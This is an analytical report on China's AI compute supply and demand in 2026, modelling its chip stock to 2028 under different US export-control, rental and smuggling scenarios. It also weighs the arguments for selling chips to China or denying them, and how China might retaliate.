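AI use in China has grown faster than computing capacity. China's AI computing power grew by 50.9% in the first half of 2026, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), which quotes the head of a state data institute. Token volume rose by 75% on the official core count, or almost fourfold on CAICT's. Providers can cover such a gap for a while with caching, better software and fuller use of their chips, but not indefinitely if demand keeps growing at that pace. The doubling of prices suggests that they have already used up some of this slack.

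The price doubled while volume rose sharply, which means use kept growing but demand grew faster than supply. The chip shortage seems to have slowed the spread of the most demanding uses and ended the period when providers offered their best models almost for free.

### Why some chips stand idle

Reports of empty data centres seem to contradict all this. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. More recent official figures are much better but still leave room. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) put China's AI computing power at 2,185 exaFLOPS at the end of June 2026 and the utilisation of the country's computing facilities at 71.4%, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). (An exaFLOPS is a thousand petaflops.)

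Those totals probably count 16-bit operations. The state data institute gives 2.4 million petaflops for the same date, which implies 1.59 million at the end of 2025 and an increase of 810,000 in six months. Half of China's expected chip production for 2026, plus smuggling at the previous year's pace, comes to about 790,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 counts as roughly one petaflop at 16-bit precision, so these chips would add about as much capacity as the institute's figures imply, compared with about twice as much at 8-bit precision. The 16-bit match also makes Zakaria's estimate of 1.82 million for chips inside China look reasonable.

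MIIT's 71.4% figure covers all computing facilities, including ordinary servers, and it may measure how many racks contain equipment rather than how heavily the equipment is used. If the figure applied to AI chips, capacity equal to about 630,000 H100s would be idle. At DeepSeek's rate, that could process 270 trillion tokens a day, over half of CAICT's national total. The actual amount of idle AI hardware could be much larger or smaller.

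Some idle capacity is unavoidable. DeepSeek's inference service used 278 servers at its busiest and 227 on average, so a company that kept the peak number only for inference would leave 18% of them idle on average. DeepSeek moves its spare servers to research and training at night, but a small data centre that does no research has no such use for them.

Long contracts also leave chips idle. Large internet companies have signed long-term agreements to secure computing power, according to 华尔街见闻's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*. A company that expects a shortage has good reason to reserve more than it needs today. Others then can't use its spare chips, which makes the shortage worse.

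A company in Hangzhou can be desperate for H200s while a data centre in Gansu has no customers, partly because what investors built doesn't match what customers want. During the boom of 2023 and 2024, local governments and companies without experience in AI bought chips, often in small numbers and from several makers. A cluster of a few hundred weak chips is useless for training a large model. It may be able to run one if engineers adapt the software to each type of chip, but a cloud company may prefer to pay more for Nvidia hardware that works immediately.

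Officials are trying to reduce the mismatch. Xinhua reported on 5 December that Guangdong province and the city of Hefei are building platforms that direct requests to wherever there is capacity, and that Beijing is writing standards to grade token factories. The central government also wants common standards to prevent duplicate, low-quality investment. These measures could allow some idle chips to be used for inference but would not help much with training.

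China can have idle chips and still be short of computing capacity, but the idle chips mean that export controls can't explain the whole problem. Part of it comes from spending money on the wrong chips in the wrong places, which Chinese officials could partly fix without importing anything.

### Adoption so far

More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to the official survey that *Libro azul de Wuzhen* (2026) cites. Six months earlier, the number was 602 million. ChinaTalk reports that the survey counts anyone who has tried an AI feature even once, and estimates that only 175 to 240 million people used AI regularly in early 2026. But the official survey also found that use of general assistants and AI office tools had more than doubled in a year, which suggests that habits are changing as well.

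Businesses are further behind in using AI. MIIT says that over 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue above 20 million yuan use it, but that use can range from a camera that checks for scratches to software that plans the whole factory. Deep use remains rare, judging by the ministry's count of more than 56,000 smart factories at its basic level, about 9,000 at the next, some 500 at the third and only 15 at the top.

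Businesses using public clouds accounted for less than a tenth of the tokens used in China in 2025. They used about 2,000 trillion, by CAICT's estimate in 经济参考报's *全国首个Token服务性能监测平台发布* (2026), out of a national total of 21,100 trillion, according to CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026). Most of the rest probably went to consumer apps and technology companies' own products, though the cloud figure also leaves out firms that run models on their own servers.

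Business use of AI is catching up quickly. CAICT expected businesses to use as many tokens in the first quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. That would be about 22 trillion tokens a day, or 16% of the official national figure for March.

### State targets

The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a goal of more than 70% adoption of "intelligent terminals", agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The plan does not say exactly what counts as adoption. If it means the share of people who have used generative AI, the first target is within reach, since China will pass 70% of the population in late 2027 if it keeps adding 100 million users every six months. Chip supply will have little effect on whether that happens, because casual users need few chips, but a target for the number of working agents would be much harder to meet.

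The Chinese government reportedly aims for 9,800 exaFLOPS of computing power by 2030. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, attributes the goal to a five-year MIIT plan from September that also projects about $532 billion of investment in information infrastructure. China had 2,450 exaFLOPS at the end of July 2026, according to 财经网's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026), so capacity would have to quadruple in about four and a half years.

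MIIT's target requires growth of about 37% a year, which is slow by recent standards. China's capacity grew by more than that in the first half of 2026 alone, and world capacity has more than tripled annually since 2022. The target is more demanding in absolute terms, because China would have to add about 1,700 exaFLOPS a year, equal to 1.7 million H100s, while its chipmakers will produce perhaps 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. MIIT seems to have chosen a number that domestic chipmakers could plausibly reach with some growth, even if China loses access to foreign chips.

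Whether 9,800 exaFLOPS would be enough depends on how many tokens AI agents use. If two thirds of the chips ran inference at DeepSeek's 2025 rate, they could process about 2,800 trillion tokens a day. That is less than six times the broad count for June 2026, which had grown almost fourfold in the preceding six months.

### Software, data and skills

Token prices are too low to stop most Chinese companies from using AI. An office worker who gets 100 short answers a day uses about 100,000 tokens, which cost 1.35 yuan at CAICT's average price, or around 340 yuan over a year of 250 working days. The doubling of the average price added about 170 yuan to that annual cost, which is too little to make an employer give up a useful tool.

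A coding agent that uses 7 million tokens a day costs about 94 yuan a day, or 23,600 yuan a year, roughly 11,700 more than at the old price. Caching may lower the bill, and the best models cost more than the average. An employer in a poorer city might well decide that an agent isn't worth that much. Scarce chips therefore hold back the heaviest users, mainly software companies and businesses that want to automate long tasks, much more than they do the typical factory.

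The nearly 70% of larger manufacturers that don't use AI must have other reasons. ChinaTalk describes Chinese business software as having fewer automated workflows and shallower AI integration than American software. An agent can only process an invoice if it is in a system the agent can reach. Companies that have spent little on software must first pay for that system, which costs far more than the tokens the agent would use.

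Officials name several obstacles to AI use. Zhu Min, the vice-president of a research institute under MIIT, said in September that affordable computing power, high-quality datasets and technical standards were all still weak, according to 人民日报's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026). In its plan for AI in the software industry, MIIT encourages software companies to pair up with users in important industries and asks for simple, cheap products for small firms. The ministry evidently believes that chips are not the only problem and that many firms lack the skills to apply AI on their own.

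The data shortage is hard to measure. China had more than 126,000 "high-quality datasets" by August 2026, and their total volume had grown by over 89% since March, according to Xinhua's *China's data economy hits 6.78 trln yuan amid AI boom* (2026). Some of this rapid growth probably came from officials relabelling existing data. A machine-tool maker also needs records of its own faults and repairs, which no national collection can supply.

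Local governments have mostly tackled the cost of computing power, perhaps because it is the easiest problem to solve with money. Beijing and Nanjing, for example, subsidise tokens through vouchers. Vouchers can bring customers to idle chips, but when the chips people want are fully booked, vouchers only change who gets them and push up the price for everyone else.

A sudden loss of chips abroad could still affect ordinary users in China, even though those chips are mostly used for training and for customers in other countries. Developers that could no longer train in Malaysia or Japan would have to do more training at home, which would take their best domestic capacity away from inference and raise prices for Chinese businesses again. Companies that use AI agents would notice the increase first, and a factory with one inspection camera would probably not notice it.

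## How long the dependence could last and who gains leverage from it

If the US closed every foreign source of AI chips tomorrow, Chinese companies would keep most of the computing power they have but lose much of what they expected to add next year. The threat of such a cutoff gives the US leverage only until Chinese factories can make up the loss. A rough calculation suggests this could take until about 2030, depending mainly on how fast Chinese memory production grows.

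### A yearly account to 2028

The calculation tracks the chips inside China and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad:

chips in China next year = 95% of this year's + Chinese output + legal imports + smuggled chips

computing power available = chips in China + chips rented abroad

Rented chips do not carry over from year to year, because the customer keeps no hardware when a rental ends. The 95% figure for owned chips assumes that owners retire or lose 5% of them a year, the same failure rate as in the earlier example of an ageing stockpile. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that American data centres are already retiring H200s. Chinese owners, however, have good reason to keep theirs.

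At the end of 2025, there were about 2.03 million H100-equivalents in China. This combines ChinaTalk's figures for legal purchases and Chinese-made chips with Epoch AI's 660,000 for smuggling. The other inputs, in millions of H100-equivalents, are:

| Input | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese output | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei, plus a quarter for other makers |
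| Legal imports | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0 | H200s that arrived by November 2026, then the rest of the 200,000 Beijing might approve |
| Smuggled chips | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, held constant |
| Rented at year-end | 1.0 | 2.8 | 4.6 | IFP's forecast to 2027, then the same increase again |

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM to provide 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and about 1 million in 2028. The account places 2027 halfway between those figures and adds 380,000 a year for Huawei chips that need no HBM. Huawei's foreign memory runs out in 2026, so total Chinese output hardly grows in 2027. The account excludes any memory smuggled in after the foreign supply runs out, as well as the 3 million Nvidia graphics cards that Chinese companies ordered in October, which are excluded because nobody knows how many will arrive.

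The three cases are identical until 2027. In the first, rentals grow as IFP had expected before the November rule. In the second, rentals end. In the third, smuggling ends too, which is the most that enforcement could achieve.

| End of year | Rentals continue | Rentals end | Rentals and smuggling end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4.5 million | 4.5 million | 4.5 million |
| 2027 | 8.0 million | 5.2 million | 4.7 million |
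| 2028 | 11.7 million | 7.1 million | 6.2 million |

The first column is close to IFP's totals of 4.6 million for 2026 and 8.8 million for 2027, as reported by ServerNews, partly because both use the same figures for rentals. But IFP also expected about 65% of the 2027 total to be on US-designed chips, which leaves about 35% for Chinese ones, close to the 38% in the account.

Losing rentals would leave China with 4.6 million fewer H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, about five times the reduction from losing smuggled chips. However, Tang and Tran warn that companies that can no longer rent may turn to smugglers. If smuggling doubled after rentals ended, China would recover only about a fifth of the lost computing power by 2028.

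In the strictest case, China's computing power grows by 4% in 2027, then by about 30% in 2028 as Chinese memory becomes more plentiful. If Chinese output kept growing by half a million H100-equivalents a year after that, China would reach the first column's 11.7 million in 2030 without rentals, or in 2031 without rentals or smuggled chips. In Epoch AI's scenario of very fast growth in memory production, Huawei alone makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, so China would reach 11.7 million by 2030 in both cases. A successful cut-off would thus put China one to three years behind where it would otherwise be.

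The consultancy Futurum's *Escape Velocity* defines a country as having escaped when further export controls no longer constrain its AI at all. By this definition, China is far from escaping in 2028, because closing the two routes would still cut its computing power by 47%.

### Compared with the rest of the world

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If annual sales keep growing at that rate, the world's stock will grow about as fast, from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 50 million at the end of 2026, 125 million in 2027 and 313 million in 2028. The 2026 figure looks realistic, because it requires sales of 30 million that year and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to supply 23 million.

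| End of year | World stock | China's share if rentals continue | If rentals end | If smuggling ends too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50 million | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2027 | 125 million | 6.4% | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| 2028 | 313 million | 3.8% | 2.3% | 2.0% |

China's share falls by more than half in two years even if Chinese companies can rent as much as IFP expected. Growth in world sales may slow, though. Epoch AI sees some signs of this, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Its forecast for Nvidia, nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, implies growth of about 2.1-fold a year. If the whole market grew at that rate from 2027, China's share in 2028 would be 4.8% with rentals and about 2.5% in the strictest case.

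Closing the foreign routes also makes China look more self-reliant. Chinese-made chips provide 43% of its computing power at the end of 2026. By 2028, their share is 39% if rentals continue and 74% in the strictest case, even though Chinese factories make the same number of chips in both cases. A rising domestic share is therefore poor evidence that export controls have helped Chinese chipmakers.

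### The arguments for selling and for denying

Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best-known advocate of selling advanced AI chips to China. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that AI developers everywhere, including in China, should build on American technology. According to notes on the interview by bsbarkur (2026), in *YouTube Research*, Huang feared that DeepSeek would release a model optimised for Huawei's chips, which he called "a horrible outcome for our nation". Developers elsewhere might then have a reason to buy Huawei hardware.

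This argument assumes that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them, and that Huawei will grow more slowly without those customers. Huang added that denying China the chips would achieve little anyway, because China has plenty of energy and can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them.

The last point is hard to reconcile with the other two. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, complains that Huang describes Nvidia's chips as far better while also saying that China has all the manufacturing capability it needs. Selling creates little dependence if Huawei can already replace Nvidia, but if it can't, withholding the chips sets China back a lot. A seller could reply that China needs the chips now but won't in ten years. That is coherent, but it depends on how quickly Chinese output grows, and Huang's remark about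 energy doesn't address the shortage of memory.

Supporters of denying chips to China argue that supply is scarce, so every chip exported there is one fewer for American companies and allies (CNAS 2026). This is plausible for new chips, which compete for the same memory and packaging. In *Jensen Huang*, Dwarkesh Patel said to Huang that Nvidia had almost $100 billion in purchase commitments for such inputs, and Huang agreed that competitors would find this hard to match. But scarcity is a reason to withhold the H200s already stored in Hong Kong only if Nvidia can sell them to someone else.

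The second premise is that China will replace American chips whatever the US does. David Feith (2026) points out in *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable US export controls pushing it to do so. He concludes that selling chips to China would subsidise its self-reliance rather than prevent it.

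Supporters of denial also reject Nvidia's market share in China as a measure of success. Chinese companies with American chips can train better models and sell cloud services in other countries, so a sale that helps Nvidia may hurt American cloud and AI companies. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, similarly argues that American chips outside China help Chinese models spread. A customer in Indonesia can run a Chinese model on American hardware, so "building on American technology" doesn't guarantee American influence over the model the customer uses.

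IFP estimated that a training cluster of B30As, the scaled-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia has not been allowed to sell to China, would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. Selling B30As to China would therefore largely remove the hardware disadvantage of Chinese developers that could afford them.

Both camps include companies with a stake in the outcome. Nvidia wants the Chinese market back. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, has published two scenarios for 2028. In one, the US tightens controls on chips and distillation, and democracies have a commanding lead. In the other, it doesn't, and China is close to the frontier. These scenarios explain Anthropic's position but are not independent evidence for it.

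### Whether denial sped up Chinese substitution

The two camps disagree about whether China's chip industry would have developed more slowly if Chinese companies had kept their access to American chips. The companies' purchases provide part of the answer. Those with a choice have mostly bought American, from the H20s they ordered in early 2025 to the Nvidia graphics cards they ordered in October 2026, which supports the sellers' first premise.

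These purchases may not have slowed Huawei. The company is short of memory and already cannot meet demand, so extra Nvidia chips mostly add to China's computing power rather than displace Huawei's chips. Huawei might keep some customers even in an open market. If the Ascend 950DT sells for about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 for $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, both offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which often matters most for inference, though the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic performance per dollar.

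In the longer run, sales of foreign chips to China could slow Huawei by reducing its income and giving engineers less reason to adapt their software to its chips. Restricting those sales has probably sped up the software work, because few companies would put up with buggy software and weaker hardware if they could easily buy something better. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on Chinese chips, and a Huawei-led team has post-trained a DeepSeek model on its Ascend chips.

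The Chinese government's decisions are harder to reconcile with the sellers' case. Nvidia obtained US licences for the H20 in August 2025, but China's internet regulator banned companies from buying the chip in September, according to *The Rise and Fall of Nvidia's Geopolitical Strategy* (Saari, 2025). After Washington permitted H200 sales, Beijing reportedly made some imports conditional on buying Chinese chips as well, in what Tang and Tran call a "70:30" ratio. They expect the H200 to be a stopgap while Chinese production grows. Beijing was evidently willing to give up computing power to protect its chipmakers, so American permission to sell was not enough to keep China dependent.

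A seller could reasonably answer that Beijing refused the chips only because Washington had cut off supplies before. Saari also thinks US officials had doomed the H20 deal by antagonising China. But this doesn't help the case for selling now, because Washington cannot undo the earlier bans. It would have to persuade Beijing that it won't impose another ban, while Congress is considering several bills that would impose one.

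Investment data don't settle whether the export controls are strengthening China's chip industry. Milton Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, argues that the controls are creating the rival Washington fears, and notes that China launched its third national chip fund in May 2024 with $47 billion. At 344 billion yuan, that fund was 69% larger than the second, launched in 2019, which was 47% larger than the first, launched in 2014. The increase was bigger after the 2022 controls, but the funds were already growing quickly. The second fund also came a few months after the US first restricted sales to Huawei, so it doesn't clearly show what China would have done without American pressure.

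Company budgets are also ambiguous. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. The ban did not cause that spending, because Alibaba announced the plan in February 2025, when it could still buy H20s. But if Alibaba can't spend the money on Nvidia chips inside China, more of it will probably go to Huawei and to Alibaba's own chip unit. By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, about nine times as much per company as Alibaba planned to spend each year.

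Some of the stronger claims on Mueller's side are about the whole supply chain. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, describes a report that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions. This is easy to believe for suppliers whose customers used to buy abroad, but much less convincing for chips that need the most advanced machines and memory, where China still lags well behind.

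On balance, denying China finished chips has probably sped up its switch to domestic ones by giving Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers and more users who improve their software. But restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory have slowed the switch, and so far they seem to have had the larger effect on output. This is consistent with what *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026) concludes, that controls can delay China but not secure a lasting American lead. These effects also suggest that if the US government denies China chips but lets it buy the machines to make them, it speeds up the switch and gives up a way to slow it.

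### Renting as a form of leverage

Renting chips to Chinese developers could in principle give the US more control than selling them. The SemiAnalysis article *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, by Patel and colleagues, defends the arrangement that existed before the November rule, in which Chinese developers used American chips outside China. The profits went to American companies, and the US could monitor what Chinese developers were doing and cut them off almost instantly. Chinese companies had slightly less reason to use domestic chips, and American start-ups benefited from the models and software that Chinese developers published.

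The strongest argument is about the ability to cut off rentals. A Chinese company that owns an H200 can keep using it after relations break down, but a company that rents one can't. In the yearly account, a cut-off at the end of 2026 would remove 22% of China's computing power. If rentals had continued to grow, a cut-off would have removed 35% at the end of 2027 and 39% at the end of 2028.

However, the US can use the threat of cutting off access at full strength only once. Chinese companies benefit from the chips in the meantime, and they keep every model they have trained. If the most important models will be trained in the next two years, giving China more computing power now in return for the ability to take it away later could be a mistake.

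The claim about monitoring is more about what the US could do than what it has done. Cloud companies do not have to report their large Chinese customers, so the US government learns little from rentals except through investigations and leaks.

It is also unclear whether renting foreign chips weakens China's motive to build its own. Beijing wants Nvidia hardware kept abroad, so Chinese developers can train on good chips there while Chinese chipmakers keep much of the home market. This suits Beijing much better than depending on imports, as long as Washington doesn't end the arrangement.

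Patel and colleagues favor limits like those of the AI Diffusion Rule, along with something like the MATCH Act, a bill that would push Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking machines with American ones. Feith supports that bill too. Defenders of renting chips to China and supporters of denying access therefore largely agree about controls on chipmaking machines, despite disagreeing about the chips themselves. Their agreement matters because, in the yearly account, doubling Chinese chip output in 2027 and 2028 would add 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, three times as much as two more years of smuggling.

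### Rhodium's scenarios

The December 2026 forecast by Rhodium Group compares two American policies. In the transactional scenario, President Trump makes a deal that channels Chinese rentals through large American cloud companies. In the enforcement scenario, the US closes off remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium then varies how well China expands its own chip production. The table gives the computing power installed in the US as a multiple of the total available to Chinese companies in 2030:

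| | Weak Chinese expansion | Strong Chinese expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Robust enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If the sellers are entirely right that enforcement would produce a strong Chinese chip industry and a deal would produce a weak one, these figures imply a fivefold American lead in 2030 under either policy. If Chinese production is the same under both policies, enforcement gives the US a larger lead. The case for a deal would therefore have to rest on other benefits, such as revenue or a lower risk of retaliation. The comparison assumes that robust enforcement is possible, which the record on smuggling gives some reason to doubt.

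Rhodium forecasts a smaller US lead over China in computing power than the yearly account implies. If the US holds about three quarters of the world's computing power, the account implies a lead of about 12 times in 2027 with rentals and 20 times in the strictest case, while Rhodium forecasts 6 and 12 times. This may be partly because Rhodium counts only installed computing power, while the account includes chips as soon as they are sold, and many wait months for a building and electricity. The two estimates are closer on the effect of closing the foreign routes, which cuts China's computing power by half in Rhodium's forecast and by 41% in the account.

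The value of a larger lead depends partly on "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to build better AI. According to Rhodium, one camp, including Anthropic, believes that the first country to automate this fully could gain a decisive advantage. For that camp, even the one year of near-standstill in the strictest case could matter enormously. Huang and others see automation as another step in normal development, so they give more weight to who controls the market in the 2030s.

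According to ServerNews, IFP estimated that the United States had about a 16-fold advantage over China in computing power for training, but that the best Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind. So far, a very large lead in chips has produced a fairly small lead in models. But six and a half months could be a long time if AI research itself speeds up.

Rhodium thinks a "muddled path" is more likely than either scenario, with fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence at the White House keeping the US from fully committing to either policy. Beijing would meanwhile continue its drive for self-reliance. Rhodium also says both policies require the US to end smuggling and unregulated rentals, because nobody will pay for licensed access if unlicensed access is easy to get.

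### China's means of retaliation

China's simplest response is to stop buying. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to TBPN Digest's *Nvidia CEO says company went from 95% China market share to 0* (2025). Refusing to buy puts pressure on Nvidia, which then lobbies Washington, but it also deprives Chinese companies of computing power they want.

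Rare earths give China stronger leverage. It refines about nine tenths of the world's supply of these 17 metals, which are used in products such as magnets, lasers and polishing materials. In October 2025 it announced broad new export controls on rare earths and lithium batteries. The rare earth rules would have covered some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material, much as the US claims authority over foreign chips made with American equipment. Beijing would have reviewed exports for advanced chipmaking case by case. It suspended the new rules after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce at the end of that month.

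In return, the US shelved its Affiliates Rule, which would have automatically extended blacklisting to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted one. Feith says the administration did this after Beijing threatened retaliation. That left blacklisted Chinese companies free to buy through subsidiaries that the US had not listed separately. The episode is good evidence that Chinese threats can weaken the enforcement of chip controls.

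China could also withhold parts for data centres. American data centres often get power inverters, transformers, optical transceivers (which turn electrical signals into light for fibre cables) and AI servers from China, according to Feith, who raises this as a security risk. Patel and colleagues add that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Dell and others depend on Chinese companies in their supply chains, and that Nvidia and AMD employ engineers in China who write low-level software for their chips.

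Such retaliation could hurt faster than a chip ban. A factory that runs out of magnets or a data centre that can't get transceivers has a problem within weeks or months, while a Chinese developer that loses access to new chips can keep using the ones it has. But each threat gives American buyers a reason to pay for other suppliers, just as the chip controls gave Chinese buyers a reason to try Huawei. Simple parts such as transformers are easier to replace than the most advanced chips, though new mines and refineries can take many years to build.

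The threat doesn't stop every American restriction. The US issued the remote access rule only days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, and blacklisted Alibaba's subsidiary Apex soon afterwards. China may have decided that losing some rentals was not worth a new trade war, or it may be waiting to see how many licences the US grants. Existing rentals have a 90-day deadline of 17 February 2027, which gives both governments time to bargain before Chinese companies lose much of the computing power they already use.
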